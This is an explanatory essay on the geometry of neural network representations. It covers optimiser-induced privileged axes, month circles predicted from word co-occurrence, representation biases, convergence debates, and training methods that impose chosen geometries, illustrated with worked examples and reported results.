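If we rotate the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm, along with all the weights that read from it or write to it, the outputs don't change. The gradient rotates too, so training the rotated model with plain gradient descent gives a rotated copy of the model we would have got without rotating. Yet trained language models do have special axes, which are the outlier coordinates that QuaRot spreads out before rounding.

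In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) ruled out LayerNorm and rounding errors as the cause and provisionally settled on Adam, an optimiser widely used to train language models. Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's typical size. On the first step, this moves every coordinate with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, the learning rate η. If the gradient is (3,4), Adam takes a step of (η,η) against it. If we first rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (5,0), Adam takes a step of (η,0) against it, which is (0.6η,0.8η) in the original coordinates. So after one step, the original model and the rotated model are no longer rotated copies of each other.

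This shows that Adam can treat axes differently from other directions, but not that it produces the outliers. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does, using a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before normalising them. They measured outliers by kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and much higher when a few values are extreme. The new optimiser and a small change to the attention softmax together cut the kurtosis of the hidden activations from 1,657 to 3.1. This is good evidence that the outliers come from the training method and that a language model doesn't need them. It doesn't settle whether the special axes also have readable meanings, which is disputed.

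### A circle predicted from word counts

In many language models, the vectors for the months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this circle from how often words appear near each other in text.

Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that words i and j occur together within a short stretch of text. The normalised co-occurrence is

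Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

which is zero if the two words meet as often as chance predicts, positive if they meet more often, and negative if they meet less often. Older language tools such as word2vec give each word a single fixed vector, called an embedding, and training makes the inner products of these vectors approximate M.

The key assumption is that M depends only on how far apart two months are, so that January and March have the same value as June and August. Suppose that for the four seasons M is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1) have exactly these inner products, and they lie on a circle. In general, a table with this symmetry produces coordinates that are sine and cosine waves over the year. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, and there are many evenly spaced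 words, the wave with n cycles per year has the amplitude

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

where σ describes how slowly the co-occurrence falls off. With σ = 1, the once-a-year waves have 3.7 times the variance of the twice-a-year waves. The two directions of greatest variance therefore show a circle, and the faster waves add ripples in other dimensions.

Karkada and colleagues checked the prediction on embeddings trained on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia, and on the hidden activations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. In both, the months formed a ring. They left out "May" when choosing which directions of the Wikipedia embeddings to plot, because "may" is also a verb. Gemma can distinguish the two from context. The historical years 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve, as predicted, with kinks at the two world wars, where an unusual amount of writing breaks the symmetry.

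The theory derives the geometry only for word embeddings. For Gemma, it gives a shape that the activations resemble. σ also has to be fitted to the text, and the theory typically predicts the relative sizes of the waves correctly but not their absolute size.

The months still formed a circle in 1,000-dimensional embeddings even after the researchers set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the chance level. They attribute this to the many other words whose use depends on the season. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" more with August than with December, so the order of the months can be reconstructed from such words. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover that order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

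The word counts fix a closed loop with the months in order, but the loop's proportions depend on how training starts. Word2vec learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context, and only the inner products between the two sets have to match M. We can therefore multiply the first set by any invertible matrix and compensate in the second. For example, stretching the four season vectors tenfold along the first axis gives (10,0), (0,1), (−10,0) and (0,−1), which lie on a long thin ellipse and fit the counts equally well. Karkada and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the two sets start training as rotated copies of each other, which the conservation law above then keeps in balance.

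Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, give a similar explanation for the parallelograms found in many embeddings, where king − man + woman is close to queen. Their model describes each word by yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and assumes that each attribute multiplies the word's chance of appearing near another word by its own factor. Taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum. "King" and "man" then differ only by the term for royalty, as do "queen" and "woman", so the two differences are equal. With d attributes, d + 1 dimensions are enough to represent the words.

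The model predicts that embeddings built from the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio will solve more analogies than embeddings built from the ratio itself, and that their accuracy will level off as dimensions are added. Embeddings built from Wikipedia text showed both effects on a standard set of 19,544 analogies. Analogies are also known to persist when researchers delete the relevant pairs, such as king and queen, from the text. In the model, this happens because every attribute affects the counts of many other words. Real attributes are unlikely to be fully independent, but in simulations the parallelograms persisted despite random noise and the loss of most of the vocabulary.

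*The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, generalises from such cases. It describes training as forcing networks to reproduce the structure of the world, because they have to model a great deal of data with limited parameters. This account fits months and years well, but it leaves out features of the geometry that have more to do with the learning process than with the world.

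### Features that matter equally but take up unequal space

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small four-layer network to report two unrelated properties of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The network learned both perfectly, including on new lists, and each property affected only its own output. But the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard one explained around 5%, according to a follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

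The outputs don't require this imbalance. Suppose one hidden neuron is 3 or −3 depending on the easy property, and another is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. The easy property then explains 90% of the variance, but readout weights of 1/3 and 1 make the two outputs equally strong. In the minimum representation-norm solutions of the previous section, the RSM depends only on the outputs, so two independent, equally strong outputs would get equal shares of the variance. Lampinen's nonlinear networks evidently didn't reach that geometry, and the imbalance generally persisted under weight decay.

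The gap arose partly because the network learned the easy property first. Training it on the hard property before adding the easy one narrowed the gap, although the easy property still accounted for more variance. The other reason is that there are more ways to compute a hard property. We saw that two neurons can solve XOR in two ways with quite different hidden layers, and a large network can mix several such methods, which spreads the variance over more dimensions. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also counted the variance explained by any combination of the four relevant inputs. In networks that had learned the hard property first, this eliminated the gap and in some cases slightly reversed it.

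How often a property occurs also affects how much variance it takes up. A property present in 10% of the training examples took up less than an equally difficult one present in half of them. In transformers that output several properties in sequence, the earlier ones generally took up more.

The easier property does not always dominate. Small networks trained with Adam and moderate dropout (which randomly switches off neurons during training) ended up slightly biased towards the hard property, although the easy one dominated earlier. Image networks with skip connections favoured shape over colour in one task, even though colour was easier to learn. In another task, with three objects in each image and only two possible answers per question, they favoured colour and texture.

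This may not be a bias, because if the network computes the hard property in several partial ways, the spread of its variance reflects a real feature of the computation. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that common methods of analysis treat variance as a measure of importance. In the first network, a plot of the two directions of greatest variance showed two clean clusters for the easy property and almost no trace of the hard one, so an analyst could easily conclude that the network had learned only half of its task.

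The hard property still had a causal role despite its low variance. When Lampinen and colleagues moved the hidden vectors along the direction for the hard property, they flipped the network's answers about it without changing its answers about the easy one. This took a smaller push than flipping the answers about the easy property, as we would expect if the hard property's two groups of hidden vectors are closer together.

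### Do networks converge on one geometry?

If data shape the geometry, networks trained on enough data might all end up with the same one. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their architectures and types of data differ. They give three reasons: a representation that serves many tasks has to satisfy more constraints, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and training tends towards simple solutions. They also show that, in an idealised case, training yields representations whose inner products match the logarithm of a co-occurrence ratio, much as in Karkada and colleagues' theory.

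Huh and colleagues measured what share of an item's nearest neighbours two models have in common. Among 78 vision models, the more competent ones resembled each other more. When language models were given captions and vision models were given the matching pictures, better language models also resembled the vision models more. But the highest scores between language and vision models were only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this shows strong agreement obscured by noise or a large remaining difference. If we count ten neighbours among 1,000 items, unrelated models would score about 0.01, so 0.16 is well above chance but far from complete agreement.

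Invertible matrices can change which points are neighbours, so equal outputs alone wouldn't explain the convergence. Something in training has to select the geometry. Ziyin and Chuang prove that training does this in deep linear networks, but their proof doesn't cover language or vision models.

Lampinen's results suggest that networks may look alike even if they share only simple and frequent features, because every network learns these and they take up most of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues found that networks trained on several hard tasks looked less similar to other networks trained on the same tasks than to networks trained on easier ones. They suggest that this might also explain why different AI models match brain recordings about equally well. A similarity score doesn't measure how much of their computation two networks share, though one could still defend the hypothesis by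 arguing that shared simple features are real agreement, such as the ring of months in both word2vec and Gemma.

Kumar and colleagues are more sceptical. They cite Huh's paper as an example of the belief that representations improve with scale, and use their two skull networks to warn against that belief. They say the network trained by gradient descent has a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what should be one concept, such as the two sides of a symmetric face, and entangled because changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent.

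"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" attributes the difference between the evolved and trained networks mainly to the order of learning. Among the ancestors of the Picbreeder skull, symmetry appeared long before anything like a skull, followed by a rough face, and the final network inherited both. Gradient descent fitted the finished picture directly, and nothing in that process required it to learn symmetry first. This agrees with Lampinen's finding that the order of learning has a lasting effect on the hidden layer.

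Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent always has this effect. They cite a 2011 study by Woolley and Kenneth Stanley, who is also one of Kumar's coauthors. Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce the website's pictures as fixed targets, and the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals. Aiming at a fixed target may therefore matter more than the choice of algorithm. Kumar and colleagues saw the same contrast between bred and trained networks with two other pictures, and they also found disorder in networks that used only ReLU.

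Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is much weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it used separate procedures for the same sum. GPT-4 got both right. Kumar and colleagues reply that better answers might hide the same internal disorder, as the correct image does in the skull example. That is possible, but the GPT-3 example can't support it, because GPT-3's fault was visible in its outputs.

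The two views conflict less than they seem to, partly because Huh and colleagues discuss large models that learn many tasks, while each skull network learned a single picture. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on two, four or trillions of skulls to see whether it eventually represents symmetry once and reuses it. The two papers also measure different things. Two networks could place the same inputs near each other and still have weights organised so differently that a small change to them improves one network and damages the other.

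### Equal outputs today and further training

Kumar and colleagues are ultimately concerned that a disordered network may be harder to build on later. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) makes a similar comparison with biology, where organisms with the same traits can differ in how readily they evolve.

Equal outputs don't guarantee equal behaviour after even one more step of training. The two-input example from the first section shows why. Suppose we train only the readout, and take one step to correct an error e in the output for one input. If that input has the hidden vector h, the step changes the readout by −ηehᵀ. The output for another input, with hidden vector h′, then changes by

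−ηe(h·h′).

The entries of the RSM therefore determine how much correcting one output changes another. In the original network, the hidden vectors of (0,1) and (1,0) have an inner product of 0, so correcting the output for (0,1) doesn't change the output for (1,0). In the altered network, the inner product is 1, and the output for (1,0) changes half as much as the output for (0,1). The two networks gave the same output for every input before the step, but they no longer do after it.

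There is little evidence on whether trained networks with matching outputs differ enough for this to matter. In the closest case, Nielsen and colleagues' distillation experiment, a new linear readout could learn the birds' attributes from some students but not from others of similar accuracy, though the students' outputs weren't equal. The skull networks' outputs match much more closely, but Kumar and colleagues looked at what happens when single weights change and inferred from that how well each network could learn. A direct test would retrain both networks on the same new picture and compare their progress.

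A network's geometry can also persist through later training. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) tracked many concepts by the region of activation space that each occupies. During the initial training of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, these regions changed throughout the network. Reinforcement learning on already trained models sharpened a few concepts at particular layers and left most nearly unchanged. Differences that arise early may therefore outlast a good deal of fine-tuning, although the study doesn't compare models with equal outputs.

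It is also hard to predict from the visible geometry what further training will do. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 1,074 questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Ordinary fine-tuning on some of them raised its accuracy on the whole set from 36.3% to 71.9%. It also sharpened circular patterns that the model already used for addition, while similar patterns with other periods hardly changed. Copying the sharpened circles into the original model raised its accuracy only to 37.3%, so they weren't enough to produce the better answers. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most did recover most of the improvement.

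## Training methods that impose a chosen geometry

Ordinary training settles on one of many arrangements that would give the same outputs. Anyone who prefers a different arrangement can express the preference as a geometry loss, a training term that grows with the distance between a layer's geometry and a chosen target. If hᵢ is the hidden vector of input i and tᵢ is where we want it to be, a simple geometry loss is

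G = ½ Σ |hᵢ − tᵢ|².

We can also define a loss by comparing the entries of the layer's RSM with those of a target matrix, which leaves the hidden vectors free to rotate together. The table lists four procedures for lowering such a loss.

| Procedure | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Coordinate change: transform the layer and absorb the inverse in the next one | Same function on all inputs |
| Constrained training: lower the geometry loss while holding the outputs equal | Same outputs on the dataset, within a tolerance |
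| Combined loss: add the geometry loss to the task loss | None, not even equal accuracy |
| Output penalty: penalise departures from the original outputs | None in advance; a strong penalty usually keeps outputs on the dataset close |

### The four procedures step by step

A coordinate change uses the function-preserving transformations and needs no training:

1. Put the hidden vectors of the data in the columns of a matrix H, and the target vectors in a matrix T.
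2. Among the invertible matrices that the layer allows, find the matrix A that brings AH closest to T.
3. Multiply the layer's incoming weights and biases by A, and the next layer's weights by A⁻¹.

This procedure can produce few target geometries. Even in a linear layer, no matrix can bend a straight row of points into a circle, and a ReLU layer or a residual stream allows even fewer changes.

Constrained training can reach more targets because it changes the weights freely. Let θ stand for all the weights, and let c(θ) be the list of differences between the current outputs and the original ones, with one entry for each output on each input. We want the lowest G(θ) for which every entry of c(θ) is zero. The augmented Lagrangian method turns this into a series of ordinary training problems with the loss

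G(θ) + λ·c(θ) + (ρ/2)|c(θ)|²,

where ρ is a positive number and λ is a list of multipliers, one for each entry of c(θ).

1. Start from the original weights, with every multiplier at zero.
2. Train until this loss stops falling.
3. Add ρc(θ) to λ. If the differences have hardly shrunk since the last round, increase ρ as well.
4. Return to step 2 until the differences are within the tolerance.

To preserve only the labels, we can replace the equalities with the requirement that each input keep its original top label. Braun and colleagues held only the labels fixed when they drew their two elephants.

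A combined loss doesn't need an original network at all:

1. Choose a weight β for the geometry.
2. Train on the task loss plus βG.
3. Measure accuracy on new data, and lower β if it has fallen too far.

An output penalty compares the network with its former self instead of with the correct answers:

1. Save a frozen copy of the original network.
2. Run both networks on each batch of data and compute the differences c(θ).
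3. Train on G(θ) + (μ/2)|c(θ)|², and increase μ if the differences are too large.

This needs no labelled data, and it preserves the original network's mistakes, which a task loss would tend to correct. We can use the KL divergence instead of the squared differences.

A toy example shows how a penalty differs from a constraint. Suppose a single activation h is also the network's output. Its original value is 1 and its geometry target is 0, so the geometry loss is G = h²/2. With an output penalty, training ends at h = 0.5 if μ = 1 and at h = 0.99 if μ = 99, but no finite μ gives exactly 1. Constrained training with ρ = 1 also gives 0.5 in the first round, but later multiplier updates move h to 0.75, 0.875 and so on, halving the error each time. The multiplier approaches −1, which means that letting the output fall by 0.01 would lower the geometry loss by about 0.01.

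A small departure from the original outputs can change the predicted label. If the top two logits are 2.00 and 1.99, lowering the first by 0.006 and raising the second by 0.006 swaps their order. The label stays the same if every logit changes by less than half the gap between the top two, but a low average penalty doesn't guarantee this for every input.

### A step that changes the geometry but not the outputs

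We can also hold the outputs nearly constant at each training step. Let g be the gradient of the geometry loss with respect to the weights. Let J be the matrix of output gradients, with one row for each output on each input and one column for each weight. To first order, a small step δ changes the geometry loss by g·δ and the outputs by Jδ.

We want a step that lowers the loss as much as possible for its length and satisfies Jδ = 0. With learning rate η, this means minimising

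g·δ + |δ|²/(2η) subject to Jδ = 0.

If ν is the list of multipliers for this constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives δ = −η(g + Jᵀν). The condition Jδ = 0 then gives ν = −(JJᵀ)⁻¹Jg, so the step is

δ = −ηPg, where P = I − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹J.

If the rows of J are linearly dependent, a pseudo-inverse replaces the inverse. The matrix P removes the part of the gradient that would change an output. To first order, the geometry loss changes by −η|Pg|², so it can't rise.

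For example, a network with one hidden neuron computes awx, with w = a = 1. For the input x = 1, the neuron's activation is w and the network's output is aw = 1. We want the activation to be 3 and the output to stay at 1, so we use G = ½(w − 3)². With respect to (w, a), the gradient of G is g = (−2, 0) and the gradient of the output is J = (1, 1). Removing the part of g along J leaves Pg = (−1, 1). With η = 0.1, the weights become w = 1.1 and a = 0.9, and the output is 0.99. An ordinary gradient step would have given w = 1.2 and an output of 1.2. With repeated small projected steps, w approaches 3 and a approaches 1/3.

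The remaining error of 0.01 is second-order in the step length, so a step one tenth as long makes it a hundred times smaller. These errors accumulate over many steps, but we can remove most of the accumulated error by occasionally adding the correction −Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹c(θ) to θ. In the example, one correction reduces the error from 0.01 to about 0.00002.

If Pg is zero but g is not, every small change that lowers the geometry loss to first order also changes at least one output. Constrained training also stops at such a point, where g = −Jᵀλ and at least one multiplier in λ is nonzero.

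The method needs more memory and computation as the number of outputs grows. With 1,000 inputs and ten outputs each, JJᵀ is a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix, which is manageable. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100 million outputs for a text of 1,000 tokens, so in practice we would have to hold only a small selection of them fixed. The choice of optimiser also matters, because if we pass Pg to Adam, it rescales each coordinate separately, and the resulting step generally changes the outputs again.

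### When a target costs nothing

A target arrangement is compatible with the required outputs on a dataset if some setting of the weights produces both. This requires earlier layers that can produce the arrangement and later layers that can compute the outputs from it.

Suppose the target geometry places three inputs at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and their outputs must be 0, 1 and 0. The last hidden layer can't have this geometry without changing the outputs, because a linear readout always gives the middle input the average of the other two outputs. The target can be imposed freely one layer earlier, because the ReLU layer and readout that follow can compute ReLU(h) − 2·ReLU(h − 1), where h is the input's position on the line. A target that merges two inputs with different outputs always changes the outputs if it is imposed on a layer through which all the information passes.

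A target geometry is easier to impose if it constrains only a few directions of a wide layer, because the other directions can still carry the information the outputs need. Even then, imposing it may worsen the network's behaviour on inputs outside the dataset, or make the network more sensitive to parameter noise, as we saw in linear networks.

Training may also fail to find suitable weights even when they exist. Most of the methods below use a combined loss or change the architecture, and the evidence that this doesn't hurt task performance is usually average accuracy or error.

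### Giving concepts their own axes

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replaced batch normalisation in an image classifier with a module that whitens a layer's activations and aligns its axes with chosen concepts. Whitening subtracts the activations' mean and multiplies by C^(−1/2), where C is their covariance matrix, so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Whitened activations stay white under any rotation, so we can choose a rotation that points a separate axis towards examples of each concept.

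Whitening also removes differences in how much of the variance each feature explains. In the earlier example of an easy property that explained 90% of the variance and a hard one that explained 10%, each would explain half after whitening. But whitening can amplify noise in directions that previously varied little.

Chen and colleagues report that the module can go into any layer without hurting predictive performance. They don't claim that the network's outputs stay identical. A general rotation doesn't commute with ReLU, so inserting the module into a trained ReLU network would normally change the function it computes, and the later layers would have to adapt.

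Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, fixed the position of one concept and left most of the arrangement to training, whereas concept whitening constrains the whole layer. They used small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow layer. The inputs were colours, given as amounts of red, green and blue. The narrow layer had four or five coordinates, scaled so that every hidden vector z had length 1.

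The training loss added two main terms to the reconstruction error:

- A separation term averages the 100th power of the cosine between pairs of hidden vectors. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37, but a pair with a cosine of 0.9 contributes only 0.00003, so the term pushes apart only vectors that nearly coincide.
- An anchor term, 1 − z·v, pulls colours labelled "red" towards the fixed direction v = (1,0,0,0).

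About 83 of the 96,064 training samples (0.09%) had the red label. In the four-coordinate network, another 0.11% had a label that drew vivid colours towards the first two coordinates, where they formed a colour wheel.

The researchers could then remove red without first having to search for it. Projecting out the red direction raised the mean squared error for red from 0.00 to 0.28, while the errors for lime, cyan, purple, black, grey and white stayed at 0.00. If the network had replaced red with medium grey, the error would have been 0.25. Permanently setting the weights for the red coordinate to zero also damaged cyan, the opposite of red, which evidently used the negative half of the same axis. (The projection formula in the paper would remove that half too, so the experiment presumably left negative values alone.)

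To protect cyan, Fraser and Wielopolski added a fifth coordinate and terms that pushed all colours away from the red axis. They still pulled the labelled samples towards it. Removing the weights then raised the error for red by 0.34 and left the errors for the other six colours unchanged to two decimal places.

The anchor did not visibly increase the error, which was 0.00 for all seven colours before red was removed. But this task leaves plenty of room, because colours vary in three dimensions and so do four-coordinate vectors of length 1. The results also come from the most selective of the best candidates among 60 training runs for each design. Across runs, permanent removal was less consistently selective than projection. Fraser and Wielopolski note that similarities and labels are unambiguous for colours but not for language, and leave tests on transformers to future work.

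### Preserving distances between inputs

A target can also specify distances without saying where any input should go. Beshkov, Verhellen and Lepperød (2025), in *Isometric representations in neural networks improve robustness*, trained image classifiers to keep the distances between inputs of the same class. Their loss was

cross-entropy + (β/N²) Σ (d(xᵢ,xⱼ) − d(hᵢ,hⱼ))²,

where N is the number of inputs, d is the ordinary distance, and the sum covers only pairs in the same class. Different classes can therefore still move apart.

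For MNIST they trained a network with four layers of 100 neurons. For CIFAR-10 they attached three layers of 1,000 neurons to a pretrained image network and trained only the new layers. Test accuracy depended on β as follows:

| β | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.64% | 84.79% |
| 0.001 | 97.14% | 85.93% |
| 0.01 | 96.79% | 86.75% |
| 0.1 | 97.01% | 85.45% |
| 1 | 96.93% | 79.28% |
| 10 | 95.17% | 25.42% |

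A weak geometry loss did not reduce accuracy and may have improved it, although the paper describes only one network for each β, so the small gains could be chance. A strong one made accuracy on CIFAR-10 collapse. The target doesn't in itself require errors, because with enough dimensions each class could move away from the others as a rigid block. In a toy experiment, the network separated two linked rings while almost perfectly preserving the distances within each. The collapse on CIFAR-10 may therefore reflect what those layers could learn at that setting, not an unavoidable conflict between the target and accuracy.

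The geometry loss also made the networks more resistant to the fast gradient sign method, an attack that changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. Beshkov and colleagues explain that if a layer preserves distances, a small change to the input can't become a large change in the hidden vector. However, their loss preserves distances only within classes. On toy data, they found that the network was most sensitive near the boundaries between classes, which an attack has to cross. They say the method protects less well than the best defences on MNIST.

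The gain in robustness is a change in behaviour, so the researchers used geometry to choose a better function rather than to represent the same function differently.

The target distances can also come from a brain. *Monkey upload* describes an earlier experiment that added a term to the loss of a CIFAR-10 classifier: the mean squared difference between the RSM of an early layer and an RSM from a model of activity in the mouse visual cortex. This reportedly also made the classifier more robust to noise and attacks.

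### Making individual neurons easier to interpret

Some targets concern the neurons as well as the inputs. In rats, a head direction cell fires when the animal faces a particular range of directions. *Learning Coherent Representations* (Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a loss called COH that encourages artificial neurons to respond to connected regions of inputs in a similar way. The more common sparsity penalty limits how strongly or how often neurons are active, but not which inputs activate them, so a sparse neuron might respond to images rotated by 10 and 200 degrees and to nothing in between.

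COH works on a table M of non-negative activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. For neuron j, it gives input i the weight Mᵢⱼ² divided by the sum of squares in column j. It then computes the weighted average of the rows and their weighted variance around it:

variance of neuron j = Σ (weight of i) · |row i − average row|².

If a neuron responds equally to two inputs whose rows are a distance D apart, its variance is D²/4. The variance is therefore higher when the inputs are less similar. COH does the same for each input across the neurons, and further terms require every input to have neurons that describe it well and every neuron to have inputs that depend on it. It penalises only the worst cases above a threshold.

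Gaukstad and colleagues prove that when these quantities are small, and the averaging doesn't stretch distances, the rows and columns have a similar large-scale shape. For example, if the inputs form a ring, the neurons do too. They tested this by training autoencoders on images of the digit 6 at 72 angles. With COH, all the neurons in the narrow layer met their criterion for preferring a particular angle, compared with 63% under a sparsity penalty and 44% with neither. The reconstruction errors were 0.011, 0.010 and 0.012, respectively, so COH changed the geometry with little effect on reconstruction.

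With two digits, 3 and 7, COH no longer selected a single arrangement: the digits formed separate rings in some runs and merged into one ring in others. The researchers say the merged solution loses information about the digit, but its reconstruction error was about the same as that of the separated solution, so the network must still have distinguished the digits in some less visible way. Adding a sparsity penalty reliably separated the rings but raised the error from 0.009 to 0.014. This increase came from the stronger penalty used to select one coherent geometry, not from coherence alone.

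They also applied COH to the word embeddings of a small BERT model with a vocabulary of 2,000 words. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, judged whether the ten words that most activated each of the 256 embedding coordinates belonged to a common category. On average, it accepted 88 coordinates in the model with COH, including ones for years, kinship terms and place names, and none in a model whose embeddings were only non-negative. The researchers advise caution about these counts, but a separate measure based on neighbouring words gave a similar contrast, 77 against 1.

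The model was slightly less accurate at predicting hidden words with COH (52.4%) than with ordinary embeddings (52.9%) or with non-negative embeddings alone (53.3%), which are the closer comparison. Training also took about twice as long per epoch. An early difficulty was that the model could lower the geometry loss without producing the intended result, by splitting the vocabulary into two clusters and pushing them apart. This increased the average distance by which COH divides its variances. The researchers countered this by also computing the loss on small groups of neighbouring words.

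Topographic training gives neurons positions in space, usually on a grid, and encourages neighbours to respond alike, as they often do in the brain. In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on next-word prediction plus a spatial smoothness loss. Its units formed clusters that responded to particular kinds of text, much like clusters in the human language system. In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Murty (2025) used a similar approach in vision and language models, including ResNet-50 and GPT-Neo-125M. They report that, unlike some earlier methods, their loss doesn't significantly reduce task performance. *Topoformer* (2025) makes a transformer's connections local, instead of adding a loss, to encourage the same kind of map.

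Part of a topographic target can be met just by reordering neurons, which never changes the network's function. If four neurons in a row have the response patterns A, B, A and B, we can rearrange them as A, A, B and B. But reordering can't make dissimilar neurons more alike. Deb and colleagues found that their models had lower-dimensional representations, which reordering can't produce either, so their training must have changed the responses themselves. Whether it preserved task performance has to be measured.

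### Training on the geometry alone

Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the answers to month questions had sharpened its circular number patterns, so Todd and colleagues tried training it only to sharpen these circles, without a task loss that rewarded correct answers.

They trained a LoRA (low-rank adapter), a small addition to otherwise frozen weights, in an early layer. The geometry loss acted on the residual stream at layer 18, where linear probes read two coordinates for each pair of variable and period. The variables were the starting month and the number of months to add, and the periods were 2, 5, 10 and 20. For a value v and period T, the target was the point at angle 2πv/T on a circle. With period 10, for example, adding 4 months and adding 14 months have the same target.

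The loss compared the average position for each value with its target. A second term kept the spread around each average at 1.25 times its original size. When the researchers pulled every question individually towards its target without this second term, questions with the same value collapsed together and accuracy reached only 45.0%, compared with about 69% when the term preserved the spread.

The table compares training on answers with training on geometry, using a LoRA of the same size in the same layer for both. The sum is the starting month's number plus the number of months to add, and both methods used only training examples with sums up to 24.

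| Sum | Original model | Trained on answers | Trained on geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–24 | 79.0% | 100.0% | 96.8% |
| 25–48 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 66.9% |
| 49–96 | 27.4% | 30.7% | 67.9% |
| All | 36.3% | 54.3% | 73.3% |

Training on geometry and training on answers seem to have performed about equally well. Training on geometry generalised much better to large sums in this configuration, but the best answer-trained configuration reached 71.9% overall. When the researchers chose each method's settings using only sums from 25 to 36, both methods reached 62.8%.

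Accuracy depended on which geometry was imposed. Imposing circles in random planes lowered it to 28.4%, and assigning the values to the wrong points on the correct circles lowered it to 10.2%, close to chance (one in twelve). Enlarging the model's own imperfect arrangement gave 61.9%, and spacing the values along a line gave 60.5%. Encoding the right variables therefore accounts for much of the improvement, but the circular shape seems to have added to it.

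The geometry could not be changed freely here because the layers after layer 18 stayed frozen, and no inverse transformation cancelled the changes to the residual stream. Suppose we rotate the period-10 circle by 36 degrees, so that 4 moves to where 5 was. Distances and angles within the circle stay the same, but if the later layers use that circle to add numbers, they may now add 5 instead of 4. Todd and colleagues therefore rotated each target to match the original model before training. If the later layers had applied the inverse of a coordinate change, the accuracy would have stayed at exactly 36.3%, as it would with any method that kept every output fixed.

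A second task shows that a closer match to the target geometry doesn't necessarily mean better behaviour. The model had to continue text wrapped to a fixed line width, and the target geometry placed the model's internal character count on a helix. Training on this geometry reduced the average error in line-break position from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Training on the correct breaks reduced it further, to 4.6, although the helix then explained 73% of the variance in the relevant coordinates, compared with 93% after geometric training.

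Training with the geometry loss also changed more than the circles it targeted. As with the model trained on answers, copying only the circles into the original model barely raised its accuracy on the month questions. Most of the improvement therefore depended on changes outside the circles, which the loss did not measure.

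## A worked case of putting one feature on a chosen shape

Todd and colleagues imposed their circles on a model whose later layers were already fixed. If somebody trains a whole network towards a chosen shape, the later layers may learn to depend on that shape or get the same information from elsewhere. A small competition, *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* (2026), produced clear examples of both. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, supplied a trained classifier and set three tasks: find the one feature that a certain layer doesn't represent linearly, explain its geometry, and train a network with an even stranger representation.

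The results below come from forum posts by individual entrants. The posts all concern one toy model and small variations on it, and they don't report how much the results vary when the networks are retrained from different starting weights.

### The feature that a linear probe misses

The classifier first uses MiniLM, a ready-made sentence encoder, to turn a short text into 384 numbers. A five-layer ReLU network then computes eight logits for whether the text contains a number, is a question, or mentions a colour, a food, a country, a person or a body part, and for what its sentiment is. Each logit is treated as a separate yes-or-no answer, so "Should I eat pizza?" counts as both a question and a mention of food. The puzzle is about the post-ReLU activations of one 64-neuron layer.

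Patryk Perduta, who won second prize, trained a linear probe on these activations ten times. It read seven of the features with 97 to 100% accuracy, but reached about 45% for "country", slightly worse than guessing. The classifier gets "country" right about 96% of the time, so the layer must contain the information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

### Three descriptions of one shape

Perduta next trained a probe that compresses the 64 activations into a few numbers and applies a small nonlinear network to them. Two numbers were enough for 97.3% accuracy, as good as using all 64. When he plotted the two numbers, the sentences that mention a country lay near the centre of the plane and the others lay farther out. Using only a sentence's direction from the centre, he could predict food with 98.3% accuracy and sentiment with 98.0%, but "country" with only 46.3%.

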